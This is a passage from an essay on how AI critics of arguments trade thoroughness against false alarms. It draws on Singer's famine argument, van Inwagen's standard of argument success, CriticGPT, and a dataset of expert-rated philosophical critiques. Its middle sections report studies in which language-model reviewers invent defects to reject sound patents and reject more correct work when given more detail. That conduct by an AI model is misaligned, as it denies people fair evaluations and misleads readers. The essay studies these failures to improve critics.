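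All three premises are contestable, meaning that someone could dispute them. Premise 3 is also contested, because informed people such as Arthur do dispute it. Neither fact makes a premise defective. To show a defect, the critic needs a reason to think that the premise is false or that its author has given too little support for it. Singer told readers who rejected premise 1 that they need read no further, which was sensible because almost everyone accepts that premise.

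One might reply that disagreement over a premise is itself a fault, at least when it is informed. If people who have thought hard about a principle still reject it, perhaps nobody is yet entitled to build an argument on it. Philosophers have debated a similar standard.

### Does any philosophical argument succeed?

In *The Problem of Evil* (2006), Peter van Inwagen discusses the argument that there is no good and all-powerful God, because such a God would not allow the world's evils. He thinks this argument fails, so he needed an account of what makes an argument a failure.

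*Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2007) describes two standards for arguments that van Inwagen rejected as too demanding. One requires a knockdown argument from indisputable premises. The other requires an argument that would convert a determined opponent, which he doubted any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could do.

Van Inwagen's own standard requires an argument to persuade a neutral audience rather than the opponent. Hu's *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* quotes his definition, under which an argument succeeds if someone could use it, under ideal circumstances, to convert "ideal agnostics" to its conclusion while an ideal opponent argues back. Everyone involved is honest and extremely intelligent and has unlimited time, and the agnostics start with no leaning either way. *The Problem of Evil and the Argument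 from Evil*, the Gifford Archives' summary of his lectures, calls the opponent an "ideal critic", whose job is to point out the argument's weaknesses to the audience.

Van Inwagen thinks that no argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion passes this test, given how much philosophers disagree. His own consequence argument would presumably fail it too.

Fischer and Tognazzini like the neutral audience but find the result puzzling. Van Inwagen rejected the stricter standards because every argument would fail them, and they ask why the same objection doesn't apply to his own standard. They suggest that an argument could succeed to some degree by making the agnostics more inclined to accept its conclusion, even if they remain agnostic.

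Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, asks how much doubt should keep an argument's audience from being convinced. Van Inwagen compares the audience to a criminal jury, which has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. A jury needs such a high standard because it is also deciding whether to hold someone criminally liable, and philosophers usually aren't. Hanna prefers a weaker standard, such as showing that the conclusion is more likely true than not, or substantially more likely. He adds that an argument could give people knowledge of its conclusion without ending disagreement about it.

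Kelly and McGrath (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, object both to the standard and to what van Inwagen infers from it. Hu sets out their objection to the standard, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose an obviously valid argument derives a substantive philosophical conclusion from premises that are common knowledge. Any reasonable standard should count it as a success.
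2. Ideal agnostics would know those premises too, and as perfect reasoners they would already believe whatever follows from them.
3. Nobody in the audience would then be agnostic about the conclusion, so the argument would have nobody to convert.
4. Van Inwagen's standard therefore cannot count the argument as a success.

Hu answers that even a perfect reasoner can know two things without ever considering them together. Someone may know that flowers are the reproductive structures of plants and that people send flowers to graves, but never conclude that people send reproductive structures to graves. An argument can therefore succeed by getting someone to consider its premises together.

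That is a reasonable defence of the standard, but it doesn't answer Kelly and McGrath's other point, that even if van Inwagen's standard is right, disagreement among actual philosophers is not a good reason to think that no argument meets it. One reason to agree is that real philosophers have limited time and usually have a view before they hear the argument. Arthur's rejection of premise 3 is evidence that Singer failed to convince Arthur, but much weaker evidence about what a neutral audience with unlimited time would decide.

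A critic that flags every premise lacking consensus has effectively adopted van Inwagen's standard, and his inference from actual disagreement to failure, without defending either. It also misapplies the standard. As Hanna explains, a speaker in the ideal debate may use claims that the opponent rejects, and if the audience might accept those claims, the opponent has to give a substantive objection. The opponent would need to say something like "people are entitled to give extra weight to their own interests" rather than "Arthur rejects premise 3."

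An argument can also fail in van Inwagen's sense even if its premises are true and its inference is valid. Hanna points out that van Inwagen himself holds philosophical views that equally qualified people reject, and believes he is justified in holding them. A reader who saw a premise marked as a "flaw" would take that to mean something much worse than that it would not convert every ideal agnostic.

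Most premises of interesting philosophical arguments have opponents, so a critic that reports every disagreement does little to help the reader tell better arguments from worse ones. Still, a reader who learns that many competent people reject a premise should probably be less sure of it.

### How much can a reader learn from a flag?

Suppose an argument has eight premises, and each has an independent 30% chance of looking contestable to the critic. The chance that none looks contestable is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so the critic flags at least one premise in about 94% of such arguments.

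With three premises instead of eight, the critic would flag 66% of arguments. An author who states her assumptions is therefore more likely to be flagged than one who leaves them unstated, even though her argument is easier to check. These numbers are invented, and assuming that the critic doubts each premise independently makes them higher than they might be in practice. If the critic always doubted either all of an argument's premises or none of them, it would flag only 30% of arguments, however many premises they had.

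Suppose a reader has 200 arguments, half of them weak and half strong, and two critics to choose from. The first critic flags 95 of the 100 weak arguments and 90 of the 100 strong ones, so an argument it flags has a 95 in 185 chance of being weak, or about 51%. The chance was 50% before the flag. The second critic flags 60 of the weak arguments and 15 of the strong ones, so an argument it flags has an 80% chance of being weak.

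| | First critic | Second critic |
|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments it flags | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Strong arguments it flags | 90 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Chance that a flagged argument is weak | 51% | 80% |
| Chance that an unflagged argument is weak | 33% | 32% |
| Arguments it leaves unflagged | 15 of 200 | 125 of 200 |

A trainer who counted only the weak arguments caught would choose the critic that flags every disputable premise. A clean report from that critic is about as informative as one from the other critic, but it almost never gives one.

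This calculation counts only whether the critic flags a premise, but a real flag comes with an explanation. A reader who can judge the explanation learns more than the table shows. If the critic points out the reversed premise in version B, she can check this herself, and it hardly matters how often the critic is wrong elsewhere. An objection to a moral principle is much harder to judge. The less able she is to judge it, the more she has to rely on the critic's track record, and the more accurately the table describes what she learns.

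### CriticGPT's trade-off between thoroughness and false alarms

McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT was more likely to catch a bug when its critique made more claims. But a longer list of problems is also more likely to include a nitpick.

In one example, a user wanted a function that opens files only if they are inside a safe directory. CriticGPT noticed that the function checked only how the file's path began, which is a serious security hole because a directory with a similar name could get past the check. CriticGPT also complained that the function opened files only for reading, which "ignores potential use-cases" such as writing, though the user had not asked for a function that writes to files. The second complaint is like telling Singer that he has ignored people who think nothing is bad. That may be true, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether to accept the argument.

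OpenAI managed the trade-off with the search procedure that pays a bonus for each highlighted passage, which McAleese and colleagues call Force Sampling Beam Search. It works in rounds:

1. The procedure forces the critic to start a critique by quoting a passage from the code, and generates four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four, and the procedure keeps the best two.
3. The procedure forces the critic to quote another passage in each of these and generates four continuations of each. It repeats the selection and continuation until it has completed four rounds.
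4. From the 28 critiques produced along the way, it picks the one with the highest sum of reward score and bonuses.

The size of the bonus determines how long the chosen critique tends to be. The researchers tried four settings, which averaged two, three, four and five highlighted problems, and used the one that averaged four as the standard. A larger bonus made critiques more comprehensive but added more spurious claims. Without the search, the trained critic's claims were more often right, but its critiques could be less comprehensive than those of ordinary ChatGPT.

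The procedure lets a developer choose a point on the trade-off without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which point would help human raters most. Finding out would have required separate training data for each setting, which was too expensive to collect. They also report that CriticGPT invented fewer problems than ChatGPT but many more than human reviewers, and that its rate of invented problems was still "quite high".

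A related pattern appears in *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models point out faults in questions with pictures when nobody asks them to. GPT-5.1 objected to only 32% of the faulty questions, but its explanations scored 1.79 out of 2 on average. The Qwen3-VL models objected to between 53% and 60%, with somewhat less precise explanations. Part of the difference in explanations may come from the scoring, which covers only the faults that a model noticed, because a model that notices harder faults will explain some of them less well.

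### False alarms on sound work

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The reviewers received clean copies of the papers and copies with planted errors, 357 in all. The highest detection rate was 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. On the clean papers, most of the reviewers had false-positive rates below 10%, and mathematical objections were the main source of false alarms.

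However, before counting false positives, Zubeldia and colleagues had a language model extract each review's clear claims of error and drop any point that was uncertain or open to interpretation. This filter suits a benchmark of objective errors, but it means a reviewer could call every assumption in a paper debatable and still get an excellent false-positive score, because the judges would never see those complaints. The result shows that current models can check facts, sums and citations without raising many false alarms, but it doesn't measure how often they over-flag contestable premises.

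*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked language models to accept or reject pieces of work, and varied how detailed a record of the procedure came with each piece. At every level of detail, the models caught at least 99% of the planted errors on average and nearly always named the right fault. But as the record grew more detailed, the share of correct work they rejected rose, by about 21 percentage points in the main comparison. The models became stricter overall, while their ability to tell good work from bad barely changed. Some models did not shift at all.

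This resembles the problem with eight premises, since a more detailed account gives a reviewer more to object to. A test that contains only flawed texts is misleading because these models would have looked nearly perfect on it at every level of detail.

Patent examination is closer to philosophy, because some of its rules depend on difficult concepts. *PatRe* (2026) tested models as examiners and found that they often invented defects to justify rejecting applications that deserved approval. They did worst on patent eligibility, which is whether an invention is the kind of thing a patent can cover. Their fabrication rate there was 72.8%, the highest for any rule, yet they missed 48.8% of the real eligibility defects. For obviousness, their fabrication rate was 47.6%, and they missed only 7.6% of the real defects.

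A critic that flags too much is not necessarily thorough. On eligibility, the more conceptual rule, the models raised more false objections and also missed more real defects. A critic of philosophy could similarly object to premises 1 and 2 of Singer's argument and say nothing useful about premise 3.

Training that corrects a mistake in only one direction could also cause over-flagging. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), researchers gave a model a false belief, for example that "at most 9" means strictly less than 9, and then trained it on counting problems where that belief gives the wrong answer. The model improved on those problems, but its errors on control problems became overcounts, and the overcounting grew as the original mistake disappeared.

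The model's explanations suggest why. In one, it listed the values below 9 as 7, 1, 13 and 7, and so reached the correct total of four. It had kept the false belief and wrongly added 13. Of the explanations the researchers could analyse, 11% listed a value above the limit and still gave the right answer.

A critic could overshoot in the same way. If every training text contains a premise that deserves an objection, a critic that always objects to a premise will be rewarded as much as one that objects only when something is wrong. The counting experiment involved a single narrow belief and did not test whether a model rejects true premises. It shows only that removing one bad rule does not guarantee that the right rule replaces it.

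Not every apparent false alarm is a mistake by the critic, as Bąba and Chudziak found with their argument graphs. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted false claims and checked whether language-model judges flagged answers that had avoided them. Human reviewers looked at 25 flags that seemed to be false alarms, and none clearly was. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error. The sample is small, so the true rate of false alarms among such flags could still be as high as about 12%, by the paper's calculation.

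In philosophy, some correct objections will not count against the argument as a whole. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) compared a language model's scores for scientific manuscripts with human reviewers' decisions. Some papers that the model scored low had been accepted for oral presentation, which conferences usually reserve for their best submissions. The model had marked them down for weaknesses such as a theory whose assumptions do not match practice. Human reviewers had often noticed the same weaknesses but decided that the contribution outweighed them. The model's objections were accurate, but it gave the weaknesses too much weight.

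### What do readers do with too many flags?

A reader who gets flags on nearly every argument may start to ignore the flags. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a report on automated checks at the education company MagicSchool, calls false positives the main way a mature set of checks goes wrong. Real failures become rare, so even with a false-positive rate of 1%, false alarms far outnumber them and overwhelm the analysts. If one response in 1,000 is bad, a check that catches every bad response will, at that rate, raise about ten false alarms for each real one.

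Defective premises in philosophy are surely more common than that, but a critic that flags contestable premises would have a false-alarm rate far above 1%. The report is a company's account of its own experience and doesn't measure how often the analysts dismissed a correct warning. It is consistent with the OpenAI code-review team's judgment that developers abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms.

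McAleese and colleagues offer some contrary evidence. They gave contractors draft critiques by CriticGPT to work from. The contractors often deleted comments and often kept them unchanged, but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own. So people do not necessarily ignore a critic that is often wrong. But these were paid reviewers with a median of five years' experience in Python, and most of the comments concerned things they could look up or test. Someone reading philosophy in the evening has less time and cannot test an argument by running it, as a programmer can with code.

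Critiques made no significant difference when McAleese and colleagues gave people a harder task. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a difficult programming problem, with a critique of each but without running any code. The researchers suspect that the critics could not find the bugs in the wrong solutions. Whatever the cause, a reader who has objections to both sides and no way to rank them is in a position close to the 51% case.

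Readers may also believe false alarms instead of ignoring them. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people looked for errors with the help of explanations written by a language model. They were significantly more likely to answer correctly when the explanation was correct, and they often repeated the errors in wrong explanations. Longer explanations did not reliably help. A reader who trusts a critic this way could reject a good argument because the critic confidently objected to a sound premise.

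The other danger is that readers will use the flags selectively. If the critic flags 94% of eight-premise arguments, a reader who dislikes a conclusion will nearly always have an objection ready, and she can dismiss the flags on arguments she likes as quibbles. She can do this without being dishonest, just by examining flags more carefully when they count against something she believes.

The evidence here is anecdotal and comes from human critics. A philosopher reviewing *Being, Freedom, and Method*, a 2017 collection about Peter van Inwagen's work, found van Inwagen's reply to an argument against theism "entirely compelling". The reviewer, also a theist, immediately added that someone who was not neutral could be expected to think so. Most readers will be slower to notice their own bias.

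One argument for God's existence uses the premise that everything that begins to exist has a cause. The philosopher Graham Oppy replied that people need to hear a lot more about what an efficient cause is before they accept a claim about efficient causes, and he listed eight groups of questions. *Arguing Successfully about God*, a review on the website Reasonable Faith, which defends the argument, says that many of his objections look like "mere cavils". A reader who rejects the conclusion could count eight flaws in the premise, while a reader who accepts it could agree with the review and move on. Neither would have to answer any of Oppy's questions, some of which may well matter.

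A critic that flags too much could produce all of these conflicting reactions in different readers. None of these studies gave the same readers critics with different rates of flagging and then measured how well the readers judged philosophical arguments. That experiment would show how much over-flagging harms readers' judgment.

### When does a flag on a contested premise help?

Critics should still flag contested premises. Premise 3 is the most important thing for a reader of version A to think about, and a critic that omitted it to avoid a false alarm would serve her badly. The harmful flags are mostly those from which she learns only that disagreement is possible.

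A critic that flags every disputable premise might write "Premise 3 is controversial." It would be better to explain who disputes the premise, why, and how much of the conclusion would be lost if they were right. Arthur rejects premise 3 because he thinks people are morally entitled to give extra weight to their own interests, while Singer sees some impartiality as part of moral judgment. The argument needs either premise 3 or something similar. If Singer's more moderate principle replaced it, affluent people would still have to give, but only until giving more meant sacrificing something morally significant.

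She can also decide whether the objection matters to her. The philosopher John Keller, in the same collection on van Inwagen, proposes that whether an argument succeeds depends on whether the particular reasoner knows it to be sound. This idea is useful here even if one rejects it as a theory of philosophical success. A reader who already thinks that morality requires strict impartiality will get little from Arthur's objection, but someone who has never considered the question may change her mind about premise 3.

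Asking for these details also discourages pointless flags. A critic would struggle to name an informed person who disputes that starvation is bad and to explain why the dispute matters to a debate about famine relief. If it does find a moral sceptic, it will have to state that the objection applies to every moral argument, not only Singer's. The requirement works less well if the critic invents opponents. A made-up philosopher with a plausible objection could mislead a reader more than a vague complaint would, though the reader can at least check names and sources.

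A developer could reduce the damage further by keeping notes about disagreement separate from reports of flaws, so that a note on premise 3 would not count as a verdict against the argument. In the earlier example, the second critic could then add a note about Arthur to any number of strong arguments, and its flaw reports would still move a reader from 50% to 80%. The notes would still take time to read, and eight paragraphs about eight premises could make it hard to find the one that matters. The critic also has to judge how much the argument depends on each premise and mention the important ones first.

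## Can experts agree on which objections to a contested premise are good?

A trainer has to tell good objections from bad ones if the critic is to raise Arthur's objection to premise 3 without bothering readers with a moral sceptic's objection to premise 1. Experts will not agree that premise 3 is a flaw, so a rule that keeps only agreed flaws would remove it from the data. But they might still agree on how good a particular objection to premise 3 is. Someone who sides with Singer could think that Arthur's objection is serious and that the remark "premise 3 is controversial" is worthless.

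### Judging the objection instead of the conclusion

Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and three colleagues built a dataset on this idea, which they describe in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (dated September 2025, preprint July 2026). They call a question conceptual if nobody can look up the true answer and no accepted method exists for finding it, but people can make progress by considering arguments. Their main examples are ethics, free will and consciousness.

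Their central claim is that, on such questions, judging an argument is easier and less contentious than judging the conclusion. They add that judging is easier when the rater can see what the argument responds to, and that rating one aspect of an argument at a time sometimes helps.

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. Bob could object that our moral attitudes depend on more than consequences, as cases about killing one person to save five seem to show. Or he could object that the theory runs into trouble when amounts of good are infinite. One can say that the objection about killing is more central and the objection about infinity is harder to argue with, without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. If Alice has already said that she is considering only finite cases, the objection about infinity is nearly irrelevant.

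The researchers admit they can give little theoretical justification for their central claim. They point out that few big philosophical debates have ended, but that both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is decent evidence that philosophers agree on which arguments deserve discussion, but weaker evidence that they would agree on how far an argument succeeds, which a trainer needs to know.

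### What the raters scored

The 951 critiques in the dataset respond to 442 position texts, which range from single statements to long essays. The researchers adapted many of the positions from books, magazines, blogs and philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques, and the researchers deliberately included some that their best automated judges disagreed about. Rating a critique of a short text usually took 5 to 15 minutes.

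Raters gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? |
| Clarity | Can a reader who makes an effort work out what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the criticism? |
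| Single issue | Does it stick to one problem? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

Centrality measures how much an argument depends on a premise, and it can take intermediate values. Suppose an author thinks that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely, and that either one would establish Z. Z is then 75% likely. If X is false, the probability of Z falls to 50%, a loss of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3.

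Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the whole position that a critique refutes. With invented scores, a critique that corrects a minor date in Singer's article might have a centrality of 0.02 and a strength of 1, a product of 0.02. Arthur's objection might have a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.4, a product of 0.4. Arthur's objection does far more damage, even though only the correction is unanswerable.

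The researchers compare only the product of centrality and strength, which also removes a source of pointless disagreement. Raters can describe the same critique as a partial refutation of an important claim or a nearly complete refutation of a less important one. For example, one position text recommends approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, and claims that it lets them express their preferences honestly without thinking strategically. A critique describes a voter who slightly prefers A to B and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose, she has a reason to vote for A alone. Cooper gave this critique a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while another rater, Lukas Finnveden, gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35.

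Some of the rubric's rules would discourage over-flagging. The bare complaint that a position does not justify its claims should generally get zero, and singling out one plausible claim as unjustified, without explaining why, earns little. Appeals to authority add nothing to strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" gets a strength of zero as an objection to dualism. Likewise, "Arthur rejects premise 3" would get zero, but Arthur's reason for rejecting it could get a good score.

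However, the product alone would not stop a critic from listing every objection it could think of. A critique that is nine tenths wrong but contains one good argument generally gets the same product as that argument would by itself. The bad points lower its correctness score and probably its single-issue and overall scores. Rewarding only the product would therefore be the same mistake as setting the penalty for false alarms to zero.

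### Aunt Dahlia and the hidden "ought"

The philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality slide from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be. Philosophers still argue about what he meant. Qu, in *Laying Down Hume's Law*, says that most interpreters think either that Hume ruled out logical inferences from "is" to "ought" or that he only raised difficulties that such inferences can overcome. One position text in the dataset claims to have bridged the gap:

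1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. Its author says both premises are descriptive, because one reports what somebody believes and the other is about whether her beliefs are true. If that were right, a moral conclusion would follow from purely descriptive premises.

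According to one critique, premise 1 already contains an "ought". But premise 1 is only a report of a belief, so someone who thinks nobody has any moral obligations can accept it, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. Three raters gave this critique strengths of 0, 0 and 0.1, and overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

A better critique is that the flaw lies in premise 2. For the argument to work, premise 2 has to imply that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, which is a sweeping moral claim. All three raters gave this critique a strength of 1, and their overall scores were 0.95, 1 and 1.

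The two critiques look similar because both grant that the argument is valid, allege a hidden "ought", and have a centrality of 1. A critic that had learned only to check inferences would miss the problem, while one that had learned only to object to premises could easily write the bad critique.

Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a strength of 0.9 and an overall score of 0.9. It noted that premise 1 is "grammatically descriptive", but then said that the content of the belief implicitly introduces an "ought", and called this a well-known fallacy. The model seems to have recognised a standard objection to such arguments without checking that the objection applied to this premise. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* calls the failure fairly typical. Worked examples in the prompt could make models reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of these mistakes but not all.

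This is an easier case than premise 3 of Singer's argument. One can see that a report of a belief does not create an obligation without having a view about what people owe one another. The raters only had to decide what kind of claim premise 2 is, not whether Aunt Dahlia is right about everything. A stubborn defender could still point out that premise 2 contains no moral words and would have no moral implications if all her beliefs were about the weather. The example mainly shows that experts can agree about an objection to a premise when checking the objection is almost a matter of logic.

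### How closely did the raters agree?

To compare two sets of ratings, the researchers add up the differences between them, writing Δ for the size of each difference:

loss = 0.5 Δoverall + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δclarity + 0.1 Δcorrectness + 0.05 Δdead weight + 0.05 Δsingle issue

Identical ratings have a loss of 0. If the human rater rated the critique's clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity scores count, with equal weight, because the other scores mean little when the rater can't tell what the critique says. Opus 4's rating of the bad Aunt Dahlia critique differed from Cooper's by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73.

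In the main test of agreement, four people rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions without seeing one another's scores, and two more rated part of the set. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours in meetings and for some more time in writing. They were told to change a rating because of an argument about the critique, not merely because others disagreed.

The raters' average losses against the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5, the best model tested, had a loss of 0.169.

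This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5. Each person's final scores are part of the average, and the model's are not. It is cleaner to compare the other raters, and GPT-5, with the scores that Cooper first gave:

| Second rater | Critiques in common with Cooper | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
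| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

All three people were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, though Kastner's uncertainty range overlaps with GPT-5's. The gap is smaller than in the test with discussion, but it doesn't depend on anyone having persuaded the others.

Many of the large initial disagreements had little to do with philosophy. Raters had often read a text differently or had different standards for how much detail a critique needs to refute a position, and sometimes they had misjudged what share of a critique was correct. For the vast majority of large disagreements, discussion brought every pair of raters to within 0.3 of each other.

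Raters had opposite views about whether one critique's conclusion was correct, but came to agree closely on the critique's strength. This result is especially relevant to premise 3. If that happened regularly, people who side with Singer and people who side with Arthur could give Arthur's objection similar scores, and a trainer could use those scores without deciding who is right. But this was only one critique, and the raters agreed only after a long discussion.

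Experts agreed less in a study without such discussions. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models propose counterexamples to definitions. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students then judged whether 60 of these counterexamples worked. After correction for chance, agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.10 to 0.38, where 1 is perfect.

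The five experts agreed on some counterexamples. All of them accepted that a stressed professional poker player refutes the definition of a game as an activity done for fun. But only three accepted a mother telling her child "You left the milk out again" as a counterexample to the definition of accusing as saying that someone did something wrong.

The two studies measure agreement differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Yes-or-no verdicts, unlike graded scores, also turn a small difference of opinion on a borderline case into a complete disagreement. Still, the results from Drucker and Mahowald suggest that a trainer shouldn't expect close agreement from philosophers who haven't worked out a detailed rubric together and discussed their differences.

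### The disagreements that remained

After discussion, three large disagreements remained among the 52 critiques. In one, raters had interpreted a text differently, and each still found the other's reading implausible.

Another critique challenged the position that lack of money does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. It compared a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, so it seems odd to say that only the victim of the government is unfree to walk. This is an intuition pump, an imagined case meant to draw out a particular judgment, and the four raters disagreed about how compelling it was, giving it strengths from 0.30 to 0.83. Raters tried to allow for what other people would find intuitive, but their own intuitions still influenced the scores.

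The last case was about a proposal that every residential district should match the country's ethnic proportions, with the state relocating households if quotas failed. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about how far the objection was already "priced in", meaning compatible with the position and obvious to anyone who would hold it. Someone who proposes relocating families presumably knows that some of them would rather stay, but may still have no answer to the objection.

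Arthur's objection could cause both kinds of disagreement. It appeals to the intuition that people are allowed to favour their own interests, which readers share to different degrees. Singer also acknowledges that his principle would change how people live, so a supporter might think he has already taken any complaint about its demands into account.

It also isn't clear how much background the rater should assume. One position text argues that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique appeals to person-affecting views, on which, roughly, an act is wrong only if it is bad for somebody. The selected child would not otherwise have existed, so it is hard to say that the choice harmed her. Many people find this convincing at first, but philosophers have raised well-known problems for person-affecting views. The raters tried to weigh the critique's initial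 plausibility against these problems, and they did not always agree. A rater of Arthur's objection would similarly have to decide whether to count Singer's later reply about impartiality.

A trainer can avoid some disagreements by choosing fuller position texts, which give the rater more context. A critique that repeats Arthur's objection without answering Singer's reply should score lower if the text already includes that reply than if the text is just the four lines of version A.

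More context does not help when a position depends explicitly on a contentious claim, such as that God exists, and the critique simply denies that claim. The researchers accept that a rater must then take a side to score the critique's strength. They found that these cases and intuition pumps together caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did, but note that different raters might have produced different results.

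Raters also found it harder to choose precise scores between about 0.2 and 0.8. When their scores in that range differed by less than 0.3, they occasionally could find no concrete reason for the difference. Good objections to contested premises will mostly get scores in this range, because they weaken an argument without refuting it. A trainer could therefore rely on the ratings to separate Arthur's objection from a worthless one, but not to decide whether it is slightly better than another serious objection.

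### Would other experts give the same ratings?

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and Oesterheld, the next most active rater, rated 211. The four main raters work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and built the dataset together. Their agreement could therefore resemble the unanimity of a panel of Singer's supporters, though the paper does not report how much the raters' philosophical views differ in general.

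Other researchers have begun to treat the ratings as a standard. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scores models by how closely their ratings of 747 of the human-written critiques match those of a single reference rater, so a model could lose points for disagreeing with one person about an intuition.

Outsiders with different views can't easily check the ratings, because access is limited. The release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, says the team will usually consider requests only from people or organisations it knows, or whose work it can assess very easily. It calls the dataset "half-baked", though also very high in quality compared with typical AI datasets. According to the note, the dataset keeps the ratings from before and after discussion, so those who get access can see how much the raters changed their minds.

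### Can models tell good objections from bad ones?

The 2025 paper also tested whether models rank critiques of the same position in the same order as Cooper did. The error measure penalizes a model more for reversing two critiques she scored very differently than two she scored almost the same. GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scores. The weakest models did no better than random.

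Extended reasoning made little difference. It reduced the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on maths and code, where answers are easy to check, and that the benefit does not carry over to conceptual questions. This guess would fit the worry about critics trained on undisputed flaws, but the paper doesn't test it. The prompt also told every model to think step by step, so even the runs without extended reasoning included some reasoning.

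Newer models do better. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 did benefit from reasoning, with an error of 0.0501 when it reasoned before rating and 0.0651 when it gave only a number. The paper describes this as a small test, and the critiques may differ from those in the 2025 ranking, so the improvement on GPT-5's 0.080 is approximate.

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and had been named LMCA. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a test of logical consistency and a test of decision theory, with LMCA making up 60% of the total. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Anthropic, which makes that model, collaborated on the index.

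Cooper and colleagues expect that a perfect judge would score only about 85 out of 100 on LMCA alone, because the human ratings are noisy. They say the best models are still well below this, and loosely estimate that models will start to approach it in about a year.

An LMCA score does not measure whether a judge's ratings are too high overall, which matters for over-flagging. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. If a judge added 0.2 to every rating, its correlation would stay the same, but it would approve many more weak objections at any fixed threshold.

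A model could also score fairly well just by recognising who wrote a critique, because in the original dataset model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong. The human raters did not see the source either, but they could often tell when a language model had written a critique, and this might have affected their scores.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested Qwen 3.6-27B, before any fine-tuning, on 100 critiques that the experts had scored at 0.1 or below. It gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. Fluent writing might explain the difference, but some of the model-written critiques had also been selected because automated judges overrated them.

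The model's ratings hardly changed when the researchers had the critiques rewritten, so the ratings did not depend much on the exact wording. They could still have depended on a confident tone or a familiar line of attack, like the complaint about Aunt Dahlia's first premise, because either could survive a rewrite.

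## How could training data, reports and tests avoid both errors?

A critic that checks only inferences can get version B right, and so can one that objects to everything. To teach a critic to avoid both habits, a trainer needs texts on which each habit leads to a wrong answer. Two more small changes to Singer's argument can produce these texts.

### Four versions of Singer's argument

Version C keeps premises 1 and 3 and the conclusion of version A, but replaces premise 2:

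- 2 (false). By giving £5 to famine relief, any affluent person can feed and house all nine million refugees for a year, without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.

The conclusion still follows, but £5 shared among nine million people is about 1/18,000 of a penny each, and Singer's supporters and opponents can both check that arithmetic.

Version D uses Singer's more moderate principle, and adjusts the other premises to fit:

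1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
2. By giving to famine relief, affluent people can prevent some of that suffering and death without sacrificing anything morally significant.
3. If people can prevent something very bad by some act, without sacrificing anything morally significant, they ought to do so.
4. Therefore, affluent people ought to prevent some of that suffering and death by giving to famine relief.

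The conclusion has the same wording as in version A but requires less. Arthur's objection has little force here because someone who gives up nothing significant has hardly any interests of her own to weigh against the refugees'.

| Version | Correct report | Critic that checks only inferences | Critic that flags every disputable premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The conclusion follows, but premise 3 is disputed and load-bearing | Wrong: finds no fault | Wrong: finds three flaws |
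| B | The conclusion does not follow | Right | Finds the gap, but adds false alarms |
| C | Premise 2 is false, and premise 3 is disputed and load-bearing | Wrong: finds no fault | Wrong: finds three equal flaws |
| D | No serious fault | Right | Wrong: finds three flaws |

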